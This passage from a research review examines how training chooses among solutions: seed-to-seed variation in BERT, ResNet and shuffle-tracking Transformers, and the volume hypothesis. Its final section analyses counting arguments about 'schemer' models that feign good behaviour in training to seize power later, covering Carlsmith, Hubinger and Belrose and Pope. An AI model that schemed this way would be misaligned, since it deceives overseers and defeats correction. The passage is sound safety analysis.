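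More recent work applies the idea beyond bits. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) considers a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons. Each neuron alone has a leap of 1, but their sum has a leap of 2. Training first finds the direction midway between the two neurons, which has a linear signal, and later finds the direction that separates them. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends staircases to hierarchies in which each term combines a limited number of earlier ones.

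### Where training and random sampling part

The leap doesn't measure volume, so a function can be hard for gradients to find and still account for most of the random networks that fit the data. Consider a parity of 10 bits among 100 and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Ten neurons are enough to compute the parity. A random network contains these ten neurons and computes the parity exactly if about 2,000 of its 102,000 weights have the right values, including the zeros that switch off the other neurons. If each weight can take 256 suitable values, Buzaglo and colleagues' bound for guess-and-check guarantees a test error below 20%, with 99% confidence, from about 56,000 examples. Nearly all random networks that fit this many examples therefore compute something close to the parity.

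If the conjecture holds here, SGD would need around 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, steps, far more than any realistic training run. This estimate is rough because the conjecture is about small numbers of relevant bits. The network has more weights than there are training examples, so training might memorise the examples, which would leave the test error near 50%. Both solutions fit the training set, but P_B would then be higher for the parity and P_OPT higher for a memorised solution.

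Reordering the training examples can also change what SGD learns without changing P_B, because whether a network fits a training set doesn't depend on the order of the examples. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies inputs produced by a random walk, where each string differs from the one before it by at most one bit. A parity's label changes exactly when the flipped bit is relevant, so comparing consecutive examples shows which bits matter.

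The paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network can then learn any k-parity in a number of steps proportional to n, for fixed k. The theorem uses a special training rule, and the paper also proves that SGD on one example at a time with a standard loss can take far longer. In some experiments, though, ordinary SGD with squared error also learned a five-bit parity from random-walk data.

More data can even make training worse. Paren (2026, *Sometimes less is more*) trained Transformers on parities of about half the input bits for a fixed 10,000 steps. Increasing the number of distinct examples slowed training so much that final accuracy could fall. In one comparison, Paren used a wider Transformer, doubled the steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and the results were worse. This can't happen under random sampling, because extra correct examples only remove wrong functions,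 so the posterior probability of the right parity never goes down.

Paren's result is weak evidence against the volume hypothesis, because the slowed Transformers had low accuracy on the training set too. The effect weakened when Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data. More data then made larger parities learnable, although training was still slower on parities the network had only partly learned. Simple fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the contrast can't be attributed to architecture alone.

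Ordering tasks from easy to hard also has large effects. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning a Transformer on a small parity task took about a million samples without a curriculum and about 200 with one. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) found that a curriculum alone became less effective as the parity involved more bits, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the model could also produce intermediate steps before its answer. These methods change the examples or the form of the answer, which could also change P_B, so they are weaker evidence against volume than reordering is.

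### Features in order, circuits in competition

The leap helps predict which features a network learns first, and an early feature can interfere with a later one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a label that depends on the product of two bits. A third bit, which agrees with the label on most examples, is a shortcut with a leap of 1, while the product has a leap of 2.

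They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little gradient, which holds back learning of the product. By the time the network would have learned the product without the shortcut present, it is right on almost every example where the shortcut works and wrong on almost every example where it fails. The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as n grows.

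LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when a constant share of the training examples are exceptions to the shortcut, the network eventually learns the product but keeps the shortcut, each in its own group of neurons. The order of learning would then affect the final mechanism. We would not expect a network trained on data without the shortcut to contain the group of neurons that computes it.

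Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the internals of networks that memorise their training data before learning a parity. The parity depended on three of 40 input bits, and training reused the same 1,000 examples. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained with weight decay. Its test accuracy eventually jumped from near chance to 100%.

Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons responsible for the network's predictions by removing those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, this left a large part of the network, but afterwards it left only six to eight neurons. The weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the others until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the rest shrank.

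A dense circuit forms first and a sparse one replaces it. The gradient account partly explains this order, because a network can memorise without identifying the relevant bits, while the sparse circuit can form only after the weak signal for those bits has built up. But gradient signal alone doesn't explain the outcome, since Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the dense circuit to weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob based their solvable model on this competition, but the model has the useful feature from the start, so it leaves out the search for the relevant bits.

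The early circuit may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained Transformers on modular addition, and before the jump their accuracy on test pairs was well above zero. It matched the share of test pairs a + b for which b + a was in the training set, so the networks had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition before they learned to add. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, early accuracy was close to zero.

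The gradient account is much less informative about which circuit a network will end up using. A function's leap depends only on the function and the distribution of inputs, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function, and neither can P(f).

The theory for normally distributed inputs covers individual neurons, but it doesn't match the circuits that Merrill and colleagues found. For a product of several inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that a neuron picks up all the relevant inputs if its starting weights on them have the right combination of signs. About half of all neurons meet that condition, which would be 500 out of 1,000, while the circuits had only six or eight neurons. The theorem assumes fresh examples at every step and no weight decay on the first layer, and either difference from the experiments could explain the mismatch.

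In five runs, the sparse circuits had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues point out that eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits if each neuron detects a different combination of the bits, and that a smaller version needs six. They suggest that the networks use variants of these designs, but the only evidence is the number of neurons.

A third design needs just four neurons. It adds the three bits and uses the total, which is 3, 1, −1 or −3, to work out the sign of the product. None of the five networks learned it. It's unclear whether volume would have predicted this. The four-neuron circuit constrains fewer weights, which favors a larger volume, but in a layer of 1,000 neurons, an eight-neuron circuit has about a trillion times as many equivalent copies. Merrill and colleagues didn't measure the volume of either.

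The signal in the task also doesn't explain why some networks ended with six neurons and others with eight, since all five runs had the same kind of target and the same settings. They differed only in their seeds, which determined both the training examples and the starting weights.

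## What varies between training runs that differ only in random seed

Merrill and colleagues' five parity runs ended with circuits of six or eight neurons, but five runs are too few to estimate how often training produces each size. Other experiments have used 50 to 200 runs per setting. Most compare networks by their outputs on unusual inputs, where networks that perform similarly on an ordinary test can differ widely.

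### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT, meaning they trained each copy further on a specific task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a standard collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the final classifying layer, which has about 2,300 of the network's roughly 110 million weights.

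The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test and on four kinds of pair where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50% on these four.

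| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Two people joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the ordinary test, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. On swapped sentences, some copies always used the shortcut, while others usually didn't. All 100 copies failed on passives, regardless of seed.

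McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to training. Their results are better evidence that there are many minima than that the minima are equally attractive, because the researchers didn't identify separate minima or count how many runs reached each one.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Testing on such data can't distinguish these networks, even if they behave very differently on other kinds of data.

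In one experiment, 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times larger. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated one.

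Some of the spread in test scores between runs is noise, because any finite test happens to suit some networks better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the standard-sized BERT, error rates on a small paraphrase test had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure for an unlimited supply of similar examples was only 0.21. For the larger version of BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that spread was real. In a similar check on ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread on ordinary ImageNet images was no greater than random errors would produce, but it was greater on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

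The pretraining seed matters too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely the ratings followed the share of women in each profession, for example by comparing "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks, and the variation partly depended on which pretrained version a network came from.

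### Networks with the same strategy lie in one linear region

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks to ask whether different strategies correspond to different regions of parameter space. Given two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the loss of the networks in between:

θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

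Two networks are linearly connected if the loss never rises above its level at the ends of the straight line between their weights. The five copies with the best scores on word-overlap sentences were linearly connected to one another, and so were the five with the worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI sentences rose to a barrier between a good copy and a bad one.

The researchers then sorted all the copies into two clusters by the size of the barriers between them, without using the HANS scores. Cluster membership predicted a copy's accuracy on word-overlap sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Networks in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts based on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Networks trained to spot duplicate questions also formed two clusters, which behaved differently when the word order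 changed. During that training, runs near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, but runs near the middle of a cluster settled more firmly there.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the splits by strategy and by connectivity as essentially equivalent. That is slightly too strong, because Juneja and colleagues found a graded relationship, in which networks near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed somewhat on the ordinary test, so their losses aren't exactly equal.

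All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and still ended in two regions, so the shared starting point did not determine which one a run reached. Sharpness, a rough inverse measure of a region's width, was a poor predictor of which strategy a network used. These results are only indirect evidence about volume, because nobody measured the volume of either region. A loss barrier on the straight line between the two clusters doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss, so the clusters could belong to one connected set of solutions.

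### Two clusters of outcomes

The BERT scores on swapped sentences were spread over a wide range, but in other tasks, runs fall into two distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the first auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but they produce different questions from "My unicorn that can sing does move". On sentences like this, a network scores 100% if it always moves the main auxiliary, which is correct in English, and 0% if it always moves the first one.

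With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%, so most networks followed neither rule consistently. The researchers also varied the share of other training sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule. The groups scoring 100% and 0% both appeared when that share was 10%, 90% and 100%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues also found two groups of runs in other tasks. They trained networks on additions of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per network size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with network size, although looking at only one run per size could make the rise seem sudden. The runs still formed two groups when scored on a graded measure based on the loss, so the split wasn't just an effect of marking answers right or wrong.

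A larger experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. The researchers reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored near 0% because they didn't give answers in the required form, while others scored 25% (the rate for guessing) or more. The training loss didn't show this split, because its values formed a single smooth cluster across seeds. This result is less relevant to which algorithm a network learns, because the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format.

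### Two algorithms for tracking a shuffle

The clearest case of two algorithms arising in the same setup comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained Transformers to follow a sequence of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and report the order of the objects after each one. The networks used one of two methods:

- **The associative algorithm** combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles.
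- **The parity-associative algorithm** first works out whether the shuffles so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible orders. It then chooses among the rest by combining neighbouring shuffles as before.

To tell the types of network apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first shuffle in a sequence, restored part of the network's original internal activity, and checked whether the original answer came back. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the order and the parity from each layer. The two tests always gave the same classification for a network. In parity-type networks tracking three objects, a probe of an early layer gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3, as expected if parity has ruled out three of the six orders. The researchers caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove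 that a network uses it.

Both types appeared even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. Both were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, so within that range they compute nearly the same function by different methods. On longer sequences, associative networks usually stayed accurate up to a greater length. They also tended to reach a slightly lower loss, so the two types don't quite meet the volume hypothesis's condition of equal loss.

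The mix of algorithms depended on the architecture and the starting weights, but little on network size. GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia networks usually learned the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity version if not.

Training on another task first could decide which algorithm a network learned. Randomly initialised networks always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents where some items tended to occur together. They learned the parity algorithm if they were first trained to predict parity. Training first on random documents had no effect. The earlier task changes where the final training starts, but not which weights solve the final task. A volume measured under the original random initialisation is therefore the same in each case and can't predict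 both outcomes.

### What outputs can't reveal about mechanisms

Two networks that extrapolate differently compute different functions, so the original volume hypothesis already covers the BERT and question-formation results. In principle, random sampling could find each rule as often as training does. These results also don't prove that the networks use different algorithms, because two copies of BERT could both weigh word overlap against word order and differ only in the weight they give each.

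Networks that extrapolate equally well don't necessarily use the same mechanism either. The 30 parity networks that He and colleagues examined were all perfectly accurate, but some relied on two hidden units and others on three or four. In language models, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared nine versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in their seeds. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word were in different layers in different versions. The circuit's location differed, but the versions could still use the same method.

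Internal evidence can also mislead, because an attention pattern can predict which rule a network follows without helping to implement it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of Transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones. But disabling some of these patterns showed that they had been suppressing the rule they predicted.

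Researchers can check a classification method on networks built to have a known mechanism. Sun and Toneva build such networks by training a randomly initialised Transformer to reproduce the internal steps of a hand-specified program as well as its answers. These networks can be used to test whether a method identifies each mechanism, but not to measure how often ordinary training produces it.

### What a seed frequency estimates

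Once every run has a class, counting runs estimates the probability that training produces each class. If 30 of 100 runs use mechanism a, the estimate is 0.30, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046

The true probability is then probably between about 0.21 and 0.39. With 12 runs, the standard error for a share near one half is 0.14. If a mechanism never appears in 100 runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3%.

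This probability extends P_OPT, which Mingard and colleagues define for a single function, to a class of networks. When the data order is also random, the same starting weights can lead to different outcomes, so the basins of attraction no longer have sharp boundaries.

The estimate applies only to the setup that produced the runs. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all started from the same pretrained BERT, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that another pretrained version could give different proportions. Estimating the probability across both pretraining and fine-tuning would require repeating the pretraining too. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that, for most models, developers have not released versions trained with different seeds, with exceptions such as Pythia.

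The proportions also depend on how finely we divide the classes. The parity-type networks that tracked three objects internally grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, but the pairings varied between runs. We could count these networks as one class or several.

### The problem of scale

Seed frequencies such as 30% and 70% are hard to reconcile with selection by volume. If training selected mechanisms in proportion to volume, that split would require one volume to be 7/3 times the other, so their base-10 logarithms would differ by only 0.37. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around the language model Pythia 31M at about one part in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which has a logarithm of about −360 million. If the logarithms of two volumes differed by 10, the rarer mechanism would appear about once in ten billion runs.

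Restricting a single weight to a tenth of its previous range shrinks the volume by a factor of ten, or one digit. To have similar volumes, two mechanisms in a network with millions of weights would therefore have to restrict the weights by almost exactly the same total amount. The figure of 360 million digits overstates the difficulty, because any restrictions that the two mechanisms share cancel out. But even if they shared 99.9% of those digits, the remaining 360,000 would have to match to within 0.37.

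One possible explanation is that the two families of solutions have nearly equal total volumes. Symmetry can guarantee this, as it does for the circle frequencies in modular addition when p is prime, but no known symmetry exchanges the two shuffle-tracking algorithms or the two rules for forming questions.

Without a symmetry, the volumes of the two mechanisms could still match by chance at one particular setting. Suppose that as a network's size increases, the ratio of a's volume to b's falls steadily on a log scale, from 10^1000 to 10^-1000. If the probability of learning each mechanism were proportional to its volume, both would appear in at least 10% of runs over only about 0.1% of that range of sizes. Yet the GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly at several sizes, and both question rules appeared with very different training mixtures. Repeated near-matches are possible, but they would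 need an explanation.

The other possibility is that training doesn't select these mechanisms in proportion to volume. If the outcome depends on a few features of the starting weights or the first batches, it isn't surprising that each mechanism appears in an ordinary fraction of runs. In the earlier example of a network with two ReLU neurons and small starting weights, the signs and relative sizes of four weights determined how many neurons stayed active, and gradient flow usually produced the arrangement with less volume. Li, Guo and Andreas could identify very early in training which algorithm a network would learn, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

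If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, even the looser version of the volume hypothesis fails for these mechanisms. Influences other than volume would have to cancel almost all of a difference of a factor of 10^1000 to produce a 30 to 70 split.

No one has measured the volumes that would decide between these explanations. Scherlis and Belrose's method estimates only the volume of the neighbourhood around one trained network, not that of the whole family of solutions that share its mechanism. One associative network's neighbourhood could be thousands of orders of magnitude larger than one parity-type network's, even if the two families had equal total volume. The local estimates could also easily be wrong by far more than 0.37 orders of magnitude.

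## Counting arguments about what a trained model will pursue

Some AI safety researchers use similar reasoning to predict the goals of advanced AI models. A model might behave well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. It might also have some other goal and behave well only to gain power later, in which case researchers call it a schemer. According to the counting argument, far more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, so a model that does well in training is probably a schemer. Much of the dispute is about what "more" means, since a large number of goals need not take up a large share of the parameter space.

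### From many goals to a probable schemer

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in detail. It assumes that the model pursues goals coherently and understands how its training works, and that performing well in training is a good strategy for gaining power. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in an episode, roughly the period over which training scores its behaviour. The argument then has four steps:

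1. To score highly, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins in this episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making paperclips or staples for all time, because each gives it the same reason to score highly now.
3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
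4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about step 4, which treats every individual model as equally likely. Bob, for example, may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. In this version, the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it.

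Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that some form of counting underlies most of the case for expecting schemers. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that meets the first two assumptions, but calls this a gut estimate.

Carlsmith also points out that training could overcome a lopsided count. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent halved the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to make up the difference. Large training runs may take over a million steps. But the halving helps only if it removes schemer goals and keeps the others, because halving both groups would leave the ratio at 2¹⁰⁰. Reward can't separate schemers from other models that score equally well, so the selection has to come from something else. He suggests that schemers' extra reasoning could hurt their performance, and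 that training would penalise some of their goals before the model understands its situation.

### Counting in bits

An earlier version of the argument relies directly on the volume experiments. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers whether the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes or similar runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. He cites the differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT as evidence for the first possibility. His evidence for the second is grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with random sampling. He leans slightly towards the second, and he applies the counting argument to that case.

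Hubinger compares models that behave identically in training to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Pascal, who represents the schemer, because he fears hell. There is only one possible Christ, but there are several possible Luthers, who could rely on different copies of the Bible, and a huge number of possible Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything.

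This count is a first approximation to simplicity, which Hubinger describes as the number of bits needed to pick out a model. He assumes all three kinds need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in the bits that specify their goals.

For example, suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify and the simplest schemer goal takes 30. Each bit left free doubles the number of possible parameter settings, so the schemer has about a million (2²⁰) times as many as the aligned model. If the schemer also needs 25 bits of machinery to connect its goal to good behaviour in training, the aligned model has 32 times as many settings as the schemer. Hubinger argues that a schemer doesn't need this machinery in its weights, because it can work out the connection while it runs. That takes extra computation, so he accepts that a bias towards faster algorithms would count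 against schemers.

He doesn't know how large the overall gap is. A gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 bits might require fundamental changes to training.

### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can give almost any output on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so by the counting argument, training should produce a network that overfits.

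Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^(4.3 × 10⁸) functions fit the training set. If all of these were equally likely, the chance of getting more than half of the other problems right would be roughly one in 10^(1.85 × 10⁸). Yet the trained network did generalise. Networks can also represent solutions that generalise badly, as Huang and colleagues' poisoned classifiers show, so limits on what networks can represent can't explain the result.

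Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely works well, but treating all its orientations as equally likely predicts that it will often come to rest on a corner. They also doubt that a model has a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. On their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so one can't count goals independently of behaviour. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

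The overfitting example shows that "more functions" doesn't imply "more probable", but it is weaker evidence about schemers. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, while a schemer would pass any test that resembled its training, so good performance on ordinary tests can't rule out schemers.

In a later exchange under the essay, Zack Davis describes a program trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, even though astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. Steven Byrnes replies that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. More examples could then rule out a strange rule about coins, but not a schemer's goal.

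Rejecting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, so the 0.1% estimate needs its own evidence. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with the input, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But Teney and colleagues found that this tendency depends on the architecture. A subtle cue in the input could also produce a large difference in a network's internal activity.

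### Functions, programs and weights

Hubinger replies in the comments under the essay that the overfitting argument misuses the mathematics, so its failure isn't evidence about a properly constructed count. Another commenter gives the example of a network that can store any program that fits in a one-megabyte file. A lookup table for the training set fills half the file and leaves 4 million bits free to take any value. If a program that calculates the answers takes only 1,000 bytes, it leaves nearly 8 million bits free. About 2^(4 million) times as many files then contain the short program as contain the table, so counting files predicts generalisation even though counting functions predicts overfitting.

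Byrnes therefore describes counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits that can take any value. Neural networks can have similar freedom, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' wide networks with disconnected surplus neurons. In many architectures, random weights also tend to produce simple functions. But Alexander and colleagues' theorem on very wide matrix factorisations shows that this doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

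Commenters disagreed about whether Hubinger's original argument counted functions. In his talk, he refers to bits, which suggests he was counting programs or weight settings. But "only one Christ" can't be a count of weight settings, since reordering a layer's neurons gives many settings that compute the same function. Hubinger says he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that many of the assumptions could be wrong.

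The invented numbers below show how much the choice of what to count can matter. There is one aligned goal, which 5,000 functions could carry out, and 1,000 schemer goals, each of which two functions could carry out. Ten weight settings produce each aligned function, and 100 produce each schemer function. The initialisation distribution makes each aligned setting ten times as probable as each schemer setting, perhaps because aligned settings have smaller weights.

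| What is counted | Aligned | Schemer | Favoured class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 1,000 | schemer, 1,000 to 1 |
| Functions | 5,000 | 2,000 | aligned, 2.5 to 1 |
| Weight settings | 50,000 | 200,000 | schemer, 4 to 1 |
| Weight settings, weighted by initial probability | 500,000 | 200,000 | aligned, 2.5 to 1 |

All four rows describe the same set of models, but only the last corresponds to volume in the sense used by the volume hypothesis. Even that volume predicts the outcome only if training is more likely to reach outcomes with larger volume.

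### Choosing a measure

A sound version of the argument needs a measure over models, the volume of each class of models under that measure, and evidence that training produces models according to it. Carlsmith says in a footnote that "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure, but he doesn't specify one.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that counting a future model's possible goals has the same problem as Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, a "random" chord of a circle has no definite meaning until one specifies how to choose it. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle.

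One reader objects that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any measure that wasn't designed to favour them. The essay's author replies that very few of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the less the count reflects how developers actually train models.

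For a network trained from random weights, the ambiguity is smaller than in Bertrand's paradox because the training code specifies the initialisation distribution. But Carlsmith is concerned with models that developers first train to predict text and then train further with human feedback. The second stage starts from the weights the first one produced. Li, Guo and Andreas's shuffle-tracking experiments showed that earlier training can determine what a network learns later, so the original initialisation distribution may be the wrong measure for predicting goals.

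### Volumes that nobody has measured

Neither side has estimated the parameter-space volume of schemers or of aligned models. An estimate would require a rule for classifying networks, and the rule would have to be based on mechanisms as well as outputs, because a schemer is defined by why it performs well. A schemer and an aligned model may produce different outputs on inputs where the schemer would stop cooperating, but developers may be unable to produce those inputs convincingly during training.

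Current methods are also far less precise than necessary. Even Hubinger's pessimistic gap of 10,000 bits is a factor of only about 10³⁰¹⁰. An error of one part in 100,000 in the exponent of Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for Pythia 31M would exceed that gap.

Evidence that training follows volume is also limited. Hubinger describes Mingard and colleagues as comparing the probabilities of particular models, but their main experiments compared only labels on small test sets, so they don't show which internal mechanisms the networks learned.

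The strict counting argument therefore fails at every step after the list of goals. The hazy version gives a reason to investigate scheming, but no basis for a particular probability. Having more schemer goals doesn't increase their total volume if the volume of each goal shrinks as fast as their number grows. Belrose and Pope show that one can't treat all functions as equally likely, but their estimate of 0.1% also depends on how often training produces schemers. They don't measure that frequency or the volumes that might predict it.
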